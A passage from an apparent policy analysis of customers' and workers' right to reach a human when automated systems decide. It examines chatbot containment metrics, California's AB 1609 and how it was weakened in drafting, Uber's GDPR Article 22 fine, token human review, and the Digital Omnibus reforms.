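A containment rate makes these incentives harder to see because it counts customers who give up the same as those who get an answer. Suppose an AI can solve 70 out of every 100 problems. The company can offer a human as soon as the AI fails, or hide that option behind several more questions.

| Per 100 contacts | Human offered at once | Human hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
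| AI solves the problem | 70 | 70 |
| Customer gives up | 5 | 20 |
| Human takes over and solves it | 25 | 10 |
| Containment rate | 75% | 90% |
| Problems solved | 95 | 80 |

Hiding the option to reach a human raises the containment rate by 15 points and leaves 15 more people without help. If each human contact costs $10, it also saves $150. A manager with a containment target would see the higher rate and the savings, but would not see that more customers went without help unless the company also tracked what happened to those who gave up.

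Klarna's claim of 25% fewer repeat inquiries is better evidence that its AI solves customers' problems than the share of chats the AI handles, since people with unsolved problems often come back. It isn't conclusive, because some of them give up or phone instead. A company could also check its records for complaints, missed payments and closed accounts in the month after a chat that the AI handled without a human.

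### How long people say they would wait

Customers want a human, but most would not wait long for one. The software executive Ori Faran's company surveyed 594 consumers in 2024, and 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant at once, a result the Senate committee quotes. Of that 81%, 12% would wait more than five minutes and a further 16% would wait at least 11. Together, these two groups make up about 23% of everyone surveyed. HMRC's average wait in 2025–26 was more than ten minutes.

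Among the same respondents, 57% said companies bring in AI assistants mainly to save money or eliminate jobs. People who believe this may ask for a human before seeing whether the AI can help. An assistant that offers a human from the start might therefore receive fewer requests for one, although a survey can't test that.

Much of the other survey evidence comes from companies that sell to customer service departments. Verint and Five9, which both make customer service software, ran the two surveys that CX Dive cites. In Verint's, more than two-thirds of customers reported a bad experience with a chatbot, most often because it couldn't answer their question. In Five9's, from March 2025, 86% rated empathy and human connection above a quick response, which is easy to say when you aren't waiting in a queue. Gartner, whose 2026 survey also found strong demand for a human option, sells research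 and advice to companies that run customer service lines.

Data for Progress, a progressive American think tank, found that 70% of Americans are frustrated by automated phone systems that replace live staff. The wording covers old push-button menus as well as AI, so some of that frustration may fade as those menus disappear.

Dada and other academics ran an online survey on how customers want to be transferred between support agents. Customers preferred the first agent to explain the problem to the second, even if it meant a longer wait, and strongly disliked having to start again. Current AI can write that explanation in seconds, though the researchers assumed that chatbots couldn't manage such a handover. A company that still makes customers repeat themselves has therefore chosen not to fix a problem that is fairly cheap to fix.

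These statements are about hypothetical waits, but they add to the evidence for early handovers from the Taobao field experiment, which used real chats. If the AI also passes on a good summary, customers may forgive a few minutes in the queue. A manager with a containment target is unlikely to try early handovers, because every extra handover lowers the containment rate.

### Paying extra for a person

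A month after promising that there would always be a human, Siemiatkowski described human service as something for VIPs. *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025) reports that he saw no contradiction and told his audience, "Two things can be true at the same time." He could be right, since a company can give everybody a basic route to a person and offer some customers a faster or more personal one, as banks and airlines have long done.

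A monthly fee for quick access to a human would help pay for the idle time that a small team needs. It could also fund a permanent team of experienced staff, who could take other customers' calls when the paid line is quiet.

But the same staff can't serve both lines at once. When a faulty update or a wave of fraud makes both busy, paying customers go first and those in the free line bear all of the delay. The company also has a reason to keep the free line slow, since people would have less reason to pay if it were fast. Some of the customers who most need a person with authority are in financial difficulty, and Klarna's agents may waive their fees or write off their debts. These customers are the least able to pay for priority. A company that sells priority could protect them by setting a maximum wait for the free line and staffing it separately, though it would lose some of the savings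 that made the paid line attractive.

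## California's right to reach a human agent

Klarna chose to promise its customers a human agent and could drop that promise at any time. From 1 January 2027, large companies serving Californians must offer one by law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Assembly Bill 1609, on 28 September 2026, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). When Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill in January, he proposed that customers should reach a person within five minutes. The final law requires companies only to try to connect customers within 15 minutes, and lets them offer an appointment instead.

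### What companies must offer

The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue, whether or not they use a chatbot. It protects people whose account address is in California. During regular customer service hours, a company must give them a simple way to ask for a human agent, such as a menu option or a spoken request, on every platform where it provides customer service.

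When a customer asks for a human agent, the company must make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to set a specific appointment within one business day. Once an agent has answered, the company must try not to keep the customer on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total, including queues for a transfer. The company may not present a chatbot as a human.

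The law exempts hospitals, even for questions about bills and insurance. It also exempts credit reporting agencies, lines used only between businesses, and phone and water services that comply with state utility rules. Pharmacies may return a call within one business hour instead of meeting the 15-minute limit, which does not cover emails, web forms or voicemail. The law does not apply to public agencies, so it does not help someone trying to reach a benefits office.

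The law also excludes free services and the free parts of paid ones. A PayPal customer in Amy Pollick's position might therefore have no right to an agent if the account is free.

The law doesn't require companies to open a channel they don't already offer on 1 January 2027. It would not require a company that closed its phone line in December 2026 to reopen it, as long as customers could still reach an agent promptly in some other way.

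### From five minutes to a good-faith effort

*Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026) described a guarantee of a live representative within five minutes. That guarantee weakened over successive drafts, which CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) presents with the changes marked.

| | March draft | April draft | Final law |
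|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching an agent | within 5 minutes | good-faith effort within 15 minutes | good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Who can choose an appointment | nobody | the customer | the company |
| Longest single hold | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Longest total hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Phone line for online sellers | required | unclear | not required |
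| Maximum penalty per violation | $10,000, only for a pattern of violations | $10,000 | $5,000 for the first, $10,000 for each later one |

Business groups asked for most of these changes. In April the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition that included insurers and technology companies, called the five- and ten-minute limits "nonstarters" (*AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots*, 2026). Five days later Zbur extended the limits and added the good-faith standard. According to an analysis for the Assembly's privacy committee, the new standard significantly reduced the burden of complying.

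In a May letter, CalChamber asked the legislature to treat any company with "commercially reasonable and practicable" practices as having made a good-faith effort. The June draft adopted that language but added the condition that the company's standards be "designed and intended to achieve compliance". The law is stricter in principle than the March draft because prosecutors no longer have to show a pattern of violations and because it now covers companies without chatbots.

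The Senate passed the final version by 29 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 58 to 18. A bill with the five-minute limit might have failed, which would have left people with less protection than the weaker duty gives them. But the compromise makes it much harder to tell when a company has broken the law.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Only a public prosecutor, not a customer, can sue under this law. To win, the prosecutor must show that customers asked for an agent during business hours and got neither a timely connection nor an appointment, and that the company had not made a good-faith effort. The company can argue in its defense that its standards were commercially reasonable.

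Courts would probably judge that partly by what similar companies do. If a whole industry cuts its support teams, a thinly staffed line starts to look normal. The words "designed and intended" help prosecutors avoid this problem, because a company's own forecasts may show that it expected to miss the deadline. In June, CalChamber asked for those words to be removed, arguing that they would invite disputes about intent, but the legislature kept them.

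Another difficulty is getting evidence of whether companies comply. The January draft called for tracking systems that would show this, but the March draft left them out. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warned in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that the Attorney General would have to rely on complaints, with no verified data on waits. The final law doesn't require companies to record or publish wait times. Phone systems usually log them anyway, and prosecutors can demand records in an investigation, but they first need a reason to investigate a particular company.

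Enforcement also requires staff. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) estimates that the state justice department would spend at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if it hired people to enforce the law. The department would probably have no costs if it chose not to enforce it.

### An ordinary week

Suppose the law covers the company that runs the imaginary support line from the queueing example, where staff get 50 calls an hour and each call takes 15 minutes. The line is open ten hours a day, five days a week, so it receives 2,500 requests for a human a week. The Erlang C formula gives the share of those requests that would miss the 15-minute limit.

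| Staff | Average wait | Requests waiting over 15 minutes | Late requests a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 25 minutes | 51% | about 1,280 |
| 14 | 6 minutes | 13% | about 330 |
| 15 | 2.5 minutes | 3% | about 80 |
| 16 | 68 seconds | 0.8% | about 20 |

The law doesn't specify what share of customers may wait too long. A company with 16 people could easily argue that it had planned to comply, and one with 15 probably could too. A team of 14 is a harder case. With 13 people and no appointments, the company's own planning software would predict that half of its customers would wait too long, and the company could hardly call that plan "designed" to achieve compliance. That share would fall if some customers hung up, but those customers wouldn't have reached a human.

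If each late connection were a separate violation, a team of 16 could in theory face penalties of $195,000 a week, and a team of 13 almost $13 million a week. CalChamber asked the legislature to rule out counting each call as a violation. The final text has no rule for counting violations, but the good-faith defence would probably protect the team of 16.

Under the 15-minute limit, this company needs 16 people to keep late connections to 0.8%, rather than the 19 it would have needed under the March limit of five minutes.

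### A day without the AI

Now suppose the AI fails for a full ten-hour day. All 1,000 callers an hour need a human, and their calls average six minutes. That makes 1,000 hours of work, but the 16 agents can supply only 160. They answer 1,600 callers and leave 8,400 without help.

The company has probably not broken the law, because a failure to comply is not a violation if an information technology outage caused it. The March draft excused only emergencies that threatened public safety, such as "widespread" outages. In August the legislature added a broader excuse, which does not require the outage to be widespread or outside the company's control. A prosecutor could still argue that understaffing caused the failure, and the law has no test for separating the two causes.

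The effects last beyond Tuesday. If all 8,400 people try again once the AI is back and it closes 95% of their cases, 420 still need an agent. Their calls would take 105 hours, and the team has only 35 spare hours a day, so it would need three days to handle the calls. Some of those customers could not get an appointment within one business day.

No company will keep 110 people ready for a day like this, and requiring that would be unreasonable. But the law could have required a plan for outages, such as a contractor on standby and a way to put customers whose money was stolen or whose medicine was cancelled ahead of those with billing questions. The law as written gives no legal protection to a company that pays for either.

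### How five agents could be enough

A company that takes calls by appointment can employ fewer people because it no longer needs spare staff for busy moments. The 500 requests a day take 125 hours, which 13 or 14 people can cover if the company spreads the calls evenly.

To go much lower, the company has to shorten the calls. Suppose its agents can only write down a complaint and explain the company's policy, and each call takes five minutes. Five people could then take all 500 appointments. Some customers with unsolved problems would book again and add to the work, but others would miss their appointments or give up.

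These five agents would meet the law's definition, which covers any employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service or support. They don't need particular training or the power to issue refunds or correct records. CalChamber asked in June whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute rule or only one qualified to solve the problem. The legislature didn't add a requirement for qualified staff.

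The limits on hold times even give companies a reason to keep agents powerless. Transferring a customer to a specialist creates a second queue with a legal time limit, which the company avoids if the agent says nothing can be done. A court might decide that such a service was a sham, and California's other consumer laws still apply, but this law gives a prosecutor little basis for arguing this. The law improves reach, lets the company decide how much authority agents have, and affects capacity only indirectly.

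### What supporters say, and the replies

The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call centre staff, sponsored the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a coalition of unions argued that people lose hours of work trying to fix simple problems, and that failing to reach a pharmacist could harm their health. TechEquity, an advocacy group, supported the bill, arguing that people deserve to reach a human when it matters.

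The main reply is that AI often solves a problem sooner, so a company should be allowed to let it try first. CalChamber asked for a rule allowing this. The final law instead lets a customer ask for an agent immediately, which could quickly overload a team of 16. The company could then offer appointments, but people with hard problems would wait behind people with easy ones. But if a company is allowed to make customers try the AI first, it can keep them in a loop, as PayPal's assistant did with Pollick. A fair compromise would allow the AI one attempt before the customer can reach an agent.

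The union also wanted to protect jobs. The Communications Workers of America's *CWA Wins Raft of AI Protections in California* presents the signed bills as part of the union's fight to keep AI from replacing workers. This law protects few jobs directly, since it sets no minimum number of staff and allows companies to use contractors anywhere in the world. The Assembly's appropriations committee could not verify how many such jobs Californians hold.

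### What opponents say, and the replies

Banks and insurers argued that time limits would make agents rush. CalChamber gave the example of a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. Checking that claim takes time, and a hurried agent might send the money to a fraudster. The law limits the wait and the time on hold, but not the length of the conversation, so an agent may take as long as the check requires. Managers with a long queue may still press agents to finish, as Social Security managers reportedly did. That risk is smaller when a team has enough staff.

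The coalition also warned that companies would have to staff for peak demand at all times. This was a reasonable objection to the five-minute limit, but appointments largely resolve it. Even without appointments, the cost is modest. The imaginary company would need 16 people instead of 13, and at $30 an hour the extra three would cost about $234,000 a year, or about 0.05% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

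Technology groups objected to a single rule for very different services. Internet Works, which represents online companies, said that the bill would discourage chatbots and that secure online tools are often safer than a phone call. The final law requires no phone line and exempts free services. It also applies to companies without chatbots, so a company can't escape it by removing its chatbot. Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) opposed applying the bill to services that businesses sell to each other. The law's exemption for business lines addresses much of that concern, and only individuals count as customers.

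The Reason Foundation proposed judging companies by whether they resolve customers' problems, whether a human or an AI does it. That would address the law's greatest weakness, because an agent with no authority to resolve problems would fail the test. It would also reward a company whose AI resolves nearly every problem. But companies could count people who give up as resolved cases. A legislature could keep the time limit and require companies to publish how many customers come back with the same problem.

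### Other rules on reaching a person

California already had a looser rule for food delivery. According to a California Legislature analysis, AB 578 requires platforms to give customers a way to contact a natural person, and platforms that use automated systems must "promptly" connect customers who have concerns to a person. The bill became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB578* (2025). "Promptly" can mean a faster response for a missing dinner than for a question about last month's receipt, but it doesn't give companies a specific time limit to plan for.

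Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, is stricter about time, with a target of answering 95% of calls in under three minutes. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and water, which have until late December 2026 to adapt. The imaginary company in the California example would need 18 people to meet that target, two more than the team of 16. A percentage target is easier to check than "good faith", but a company can meet it while the other 5% of callers wait for hours.

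Since June 2026, an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance has given consumers a right to human intervention when a seller uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. It is mainly meant to help people understand what they are buying, so it does not require the human to reverse a decision. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could give consumers access to a human in other services, but any proposal would need approval from the European Parliament and national governments. New York City has also proposed rules.

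The effect of a time limit depends on what counts as the end of the wait. Social Security counted an accepted callback as a wait of zero minutes, and California's law likewise treats a next-day appointment as equal to an immediate connection, even when a thief is emptying the customer's account. A better rule would set a shorter limit for urgent cases and count an appointment as kept only once an agent has spoken to the customer.

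California has no enforcement record yet because the duties have not started. The first signs of compliance come from the software suppliers Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys, which are building the handover to a human into their AI products, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). These products could log every request for an agent, how long it took to connect and whether the customer came back. Prosecutors could use this data, which the law does not require companies to keep.

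## Uber's deactivated drivers and Article 22 of the GDPR

California's law gets customers through to an agent who may have no power to help them. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts the decisions themselves, forbidding organisations to let a machine alone make certain decisions about people. Where it allows exceptions, it usually gives the person a right to human review. Uber drivers complained in 2020, and in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts and for telling drivers too little about it.

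### What Article 22 covers

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions that must all hold for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect.

Many automated systems only produce a score, which another organisation uses to make a decision such as refusing a loan. The German credit bureau SCHUFA calculates such scores for lenders. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, SCHUFA could have argued that it only calculated a number, and the bank could have argued that one of its employees made the decision. German courts now apply Article 22 to ordinary businesses. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran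 automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes, according to PPC Land.

Cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of a similarly significant effect are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Cutting off a driver's income is also significant enough to qualify, though choosing which advert somebody sees usually isn't.

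Organisations most often dispute whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines written in 2017, European regulators said that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human merely rubber-stamps it. They also read the article as a ban, although its wording speaks of a person's right, and the Court of Justice took the same view in the SCHUFA case. Under a ban, a company must involve a human in every decision the article covers, whether or not anybody asks. This protects people who have never heard of the rule. In a survey the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

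### Three exceptions

An organisation may fully automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. To base such a decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, the organisation needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

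Under Article 22, a person has to make the decision before it takes effect unless an exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the machine decides first, and a person looks at the case only if someone objects.

Companies therefore have good reason to argue that automation is necessary for their contracts. The 2017 guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly and rule out the exception where a less intrusive method would work as well. But the regulators also accepted that volume can make human involvement impractical, and gave the example of a job advert that attracts tens of thousands of applications. A company's staffing therefore affects its legal argument. A company with 50 experienced reviewers will struggle to show that it had to automate, but if it lets them go, it can argue that it has thousands of cases and nobody to read them. A court might reject that argument because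 the company created the shortage, but Article 22 does not settle whether it should.

To contest a decision, a person also has to know how the organisation reached it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to take its claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer.

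### How Uber deactivated drivers

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and passenger ratings. Sterling (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software could temporarily suspend drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, either taking a detour to inflate the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Low ratings also led to temporary suspension and, if they persisted, permanent deactivation, according to the regulator. Drivers could not earn through Uber once they were suspended or deactivated.

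These signals can be accurate and still mislead, like the flight records in Michael Boylan's child benefit case. A passenger may have asked for the detour, or given one star because of the traffic. Uber could give the software more data, but only the driver and the passenger know some of these facts.

In 2020, the French regulator, CNIL, received a complaint from a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL passed the investigation to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's account of the outcome, *Automated decisions* (2026), reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in both the fraud suspensions and the deactivations for low ratings.

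Uber disputes this and says it will appeal. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a human reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud, that it had never automated permanent deactivation for low ratings, and that its policies allow drivers to dispute a suspension. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports a slightly different statement to another outlet, that Uber "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. This suggests that it once did, though the wording may be the reporter's.

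Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, overstates the amount per affected driver. The regulator has not published a total, so outsiders can't tell how many drivers lost income or for how long.

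### Two reviewers in Kraków

Four drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber after it permanently deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud, which they denied. They argued that an algorithm had dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated anybody. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

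The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed that ruling in April 2023. It described the human role as little more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and none of them had spoken to the drivers before deciding. The court ordered Uber to give drivers information about how it had reached the decisions.

The two courts disagreed about the same reviewers because the lower court was satisfied that they existed, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what they had done. Two reviewers who must agree will still both miss whatever the records leave out if they read the same fraud flag and trip records. Calling the driver would probably have been a better safeguard than adding a second reviewer.

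The drivers' route to a human failed at least two of the three tests. It failed on reach because drivers had no chance to speak to the people deciding their case, and on authority because reviewers who have only the company's records can do little except confirm them. Nobody outside Uber knows how many cases each reviewer handled, so the rulings don't show whether the team was too small or was never told to call anyone.

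### A fine after six years

The fine came six years after the complaint and four years after the conduct ended. The regulator confirmed that Uber had stopped the practice, but that was little help to a driver who lost an account in 2019 and needed the income then. The fine goes to the state, not the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

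European regulators may fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the fine is 1.85% of that, a little under half the maximum. It is the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta. A fine this large gives other companies a reason to employ reviewers. It would pay for 1,000 reviewers, at €60,000 a year each, for almost 14 years.

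Fines are a weaker deterrent if companies expect to avoid them. Uber is still fighting Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024, and an analysis that PPC Land cites found that companies had overturned or were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. The Dutch regulator issued fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023.

If a company refuses someone a proper review, they can complain to the regulator, but they then have to wait for another small team, and AI makes such complaints easier to file. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, warned that rising numbers of complaints, partly driven by AI, were stretching those regulators' capacity.

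### Telling real review from token review

In March 2025, the Dutch regulator consulted on draft guidance that was more detailed than the 2017 guidelines. Under the draft, reviewers must have genuine power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it. The draft also treats working conditions as part of the test, because a reviewer who is under time pressure or whose screen hides relevant information may approve a bad decision despite having the power to reject it. Spain's regulator similarly looks at whether the reviewer has the competence, time and information to reach an independent view.

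These criteria help an investigator choose which records to ask for. For Uber's reviewers they would include:

- how long each review took, compared with the time needed to read the trip records
- whether the reviewer saw anything besides the software's own flag
- how often a review ended with the driver keeping the account
- what happened to reviewers who often disagreed with the software.

A company can meet some of these requirements on paper. It can write the power to overrule into a job description and certify a reviewer as competent after one day of training. Time is harder to fake, because software usually logs when a reviewer opens and closes a case. If a reviewer spent 40 seconds on a file that takes ten minutes to read, the log is enough to show that the review was inadequate, whatever the reviewer was thinking.

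A low reversal rate is weaker evidence, but the company could test its reviewers by slipping in a few cases whose correct answers it already knows. Researchers have used experiments to study the separate question of whether people with enough time and authority catch a machine's errors.

### No minimum number of reviewers

Article 22 doesn't specify how many reviewers a company must employ, how many cases each may handle, or how soon the human review must happen. The GDPR's general deadline applies instead. It gives an organisation one month to respond to a request, and two more if the request is complex, and a deactivated driver may have no income during that time.

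Suppose a delivery platform employs four people to review couriers flagged by its software, which flags 1,000 a week. A proper review takes 30 minutes, including a call to the courier, and each reviewer can spend 35 hours a week on cases. If a human has to decide every case, the platform needs 15 reviewers. If the software may decide first and 400 couriers object, it needs six.

| | Human decides every case | Human reviews objections |
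|---|---|---|
| Cases a week | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reviewers needed | 15 | 6 |
| What happens with four | about 8 minutes per case | waiting list grows by 120 a week |

The same shortage produces two failures. If a human has to approve each case before the software can suspend anyone, the four reviewers have about eight minutes per case for work that takes 30, so they skip the call and approve what the software proposes. If they review only objections, they can do each one properly but finish only 280 a week. After ten weeks, 1,200 couriers are waiting, and a new objection takes more than a month to resolve.

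A regulator would find the second failure more easily, since it involves a missed deadline and 1,200 angry people. A platform under pressure would probably prefer quick approvals because they leave no queue, and it might not notice that it had turned a lawful process into a solely automated one.

The EU has gone further for platform workers in the Platform Work Directive, which reserves suspensions and terminations for humans and requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" to oversee their systems. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and they are protected from dismissal for doing so. A platform must answer a worker's request for review within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so no court has yet decided how many people are sufficient. Even without a number,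 an inspector could use this wording to ask why four people are doing the work of 15, a question Article 22 raises only indirectly.

### The UK puts the human after the decision

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now automate significant decisions without relying on a contract, consent or a specific law, unless they involve sensitive data. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

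This reduces the number of reviewers the imaginary platform needs from 15 to six. Those six would also do more useful work, because they would spend their time on couriers who have something to say, and reviewing 400 cases honestly is better than approving 1,000 without reading them.

But the change leaves out the 600 couriers who don't object. Some of them did cheat. Others never saw the message, didn't know they could object, or found other work. Many people in Michigan who never appealed were innocent, and these couriers may well be too. A right to review on request doesn't help such people unless the company also checks a sample of uncontested cases.

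UK law gives people no more control over staffing than EU law does. A shortage of reviewers does more damage in the UK, because the law there relies entirely on review after the decision. A ban would stop a company without reviewers from making the decision, but the UK rules let it continue while objections accumulate.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful, instead of a right not to face them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by a machine.

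A sensible argument for the new wording is that companies could no longer strengthen their legal case for automating by dismissing their reviewers. A lender could let AI approve loans in seconds and keep experienced people for the refusals that customers dispute.

The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned that automation could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention a formality. This is a prediction about how companies would behave, since the safeguards of human review would remain in the text. The Uber rulings make it plausible, because human review at Uber was largely a formality even under the stricter rule.

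PPC Land suggests that the Commission's text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. Uber would have had a stronger argument that it could automate suspensions as part of its contract with drivers. It would still have had to show that the suspensions were necessary for that contract, that it had told drivers how the system worked, and that drivers could get a real review. The regulator found against Uber on the second point and the appeal court on the third.

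In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised serious concerns about the package's changes to the GDPR, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). National governments in the Council of the EU took that opinion into account when they redrafted the text. Their first draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the governments' version preserved both the ban and the individual right.

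But the governments kept much of the Commission's easing of the contract exception in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. According to the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the fact that a human could also take a decision would not prevent a company from automating it. So Article 22 would remain a ban, but its widest commercial exception would become easier to use.

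Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the last changes before the vote concerned trade secrets and small companies. The June approach to Article 22 has therefore probably survived. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament also has a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the political camps still far apart in early October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The present Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a final text.

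### Whether the law should guarantee a human at all

Uber's case gives a good deal of support to Adams-Prassl's conclusion that the right to a human decision has failed on all its aims. Drivers lost their income without a hearing, Uber's human reviewers were close to symbolic, and the regulator took six years. A right that works this badly against one of the best-known companies in the world is unlikely to do much for someone refused a loan by a small lender.

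Yet much of this was a failure of enforcement. A regulator that takes six years to investigate missing reviewers could take just as long to investigate a badly designed algorithm, so the alternative, involving people in a system's design and checking its overall effects, would face the same delay. The Court of Appeal also distinguished symbolic review from real review once it asked for evidence, which shows that a court can apply the test, even though the drivers waited about two and a half years after filing their claim, too long to save anybody's job.

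Huq's objection would stand even if regulators acted quickly. He rejected four possible grounds for the right: that humans are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that the state owes them individual and reasoned treatment, and that automated decisions harm third parties. He proposed instead a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated" machine decision.

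A system is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens. Of all the drivers to whom it gives a 95% chance of having committed fraud, about 95% should have committed it. Most human reviewers would fail this standard, but checking a system against it takes few staff. If the system's error rate is about 5%, a company could investigate 200 random cases and learn the rate to within about three percentage points. At an hour per case, this would take one person less than six weeks, whether the company has ten thousand cases or a million. Individual review takes more work as more people object.

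Calibration doesn't protect individual drivers from wrongful suspension, though. If Uber suspended 1,000 drivers, each with a correctly estimated 95% probability of guilt, about 50 innocent drivers would be out of work even though the system met Huq's standard. Those drivers need someone to look at their own cases. Current AI could do some of this, since it can take a driver's account, compare it with the trip records and explain its answer. It would be bad at catching its own errors if it relied on the same data and assumptions, but a company could use a different model for appeals.

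Someone also has to find out which drivers were guilty before the system's calibration can be measured. If a company counts every driver who doesn't object as guilty, its system will look better calibrated than it is. Michigan made this mistake when its MiDAS system recorded a failure to respond as fraud. The 200 random investigations therefore have to include drivers who never complained, so a right to a well-calibrated machine still depends on a few people with enough experience to find out what happened.

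Some defenders of human judgement don't rely on accuracy. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that people who judge others should be liable to judgement themselves, as a juror might one day stand trial. Better AI can't answer this argument, because a machine can never be in the defendant's position. The argument is convincing for criminal courts but weaker for Uber, because its reviewers in Kraków were not at risk of losing a driver's account in London.

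In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend something closer to paragraph 3 of Article 22. They focus on the chance to challenge a decision and on the notice and procedure that make a challenge possible. Their approach fits the Uber evidence best, because the drivers mainly complained that they had no effective way to answer the accusation. A human who approved the suspension without hearing them would not have changed that. The approach also fits Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's finding that job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether the system made many mistakes or few.

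Contesting a decision afterwards works well if waiting does the person little harm. A refused borrower can often apply elsewhere the same day, but a suspended driver who depends on one app loses money every hour. In cases like the driver's, the law could let a machine flag the driver but require a human to hear the driver's side before the suspension takes effect, with an exception for suspected violence. Some drivers would go on inflating fares until they were heard, but Uber can refund a passenger for an unnecessary detour much more easily than it can give a driver back a month of lost work.

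## Doctors who sign off denials at US health insurers

Uber's drivers wanted somebody to hear their side before the company closed their accounts. On paper, US health insurance comes closer to offering this. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and patients can appeal a denial. Both safeguards can cost insurers little. At Cigna, one of the largest insurers, doctors could sign denials without opening the patient's file, and few patients across the industry appeal.

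### How a denial reaches a doctor

An insurer decides whether to pay either before treatment, when the patient's doctor asks for approval (prior authorisation), or afterwards, when the doctor sends a claim. In both cases, software can check the request against the insurer's coverage rules and approve it if it meets them. If it doesn't, a nurse typically screens it and passes it to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer and can refuse to pay for care they judge medically unnecessary.

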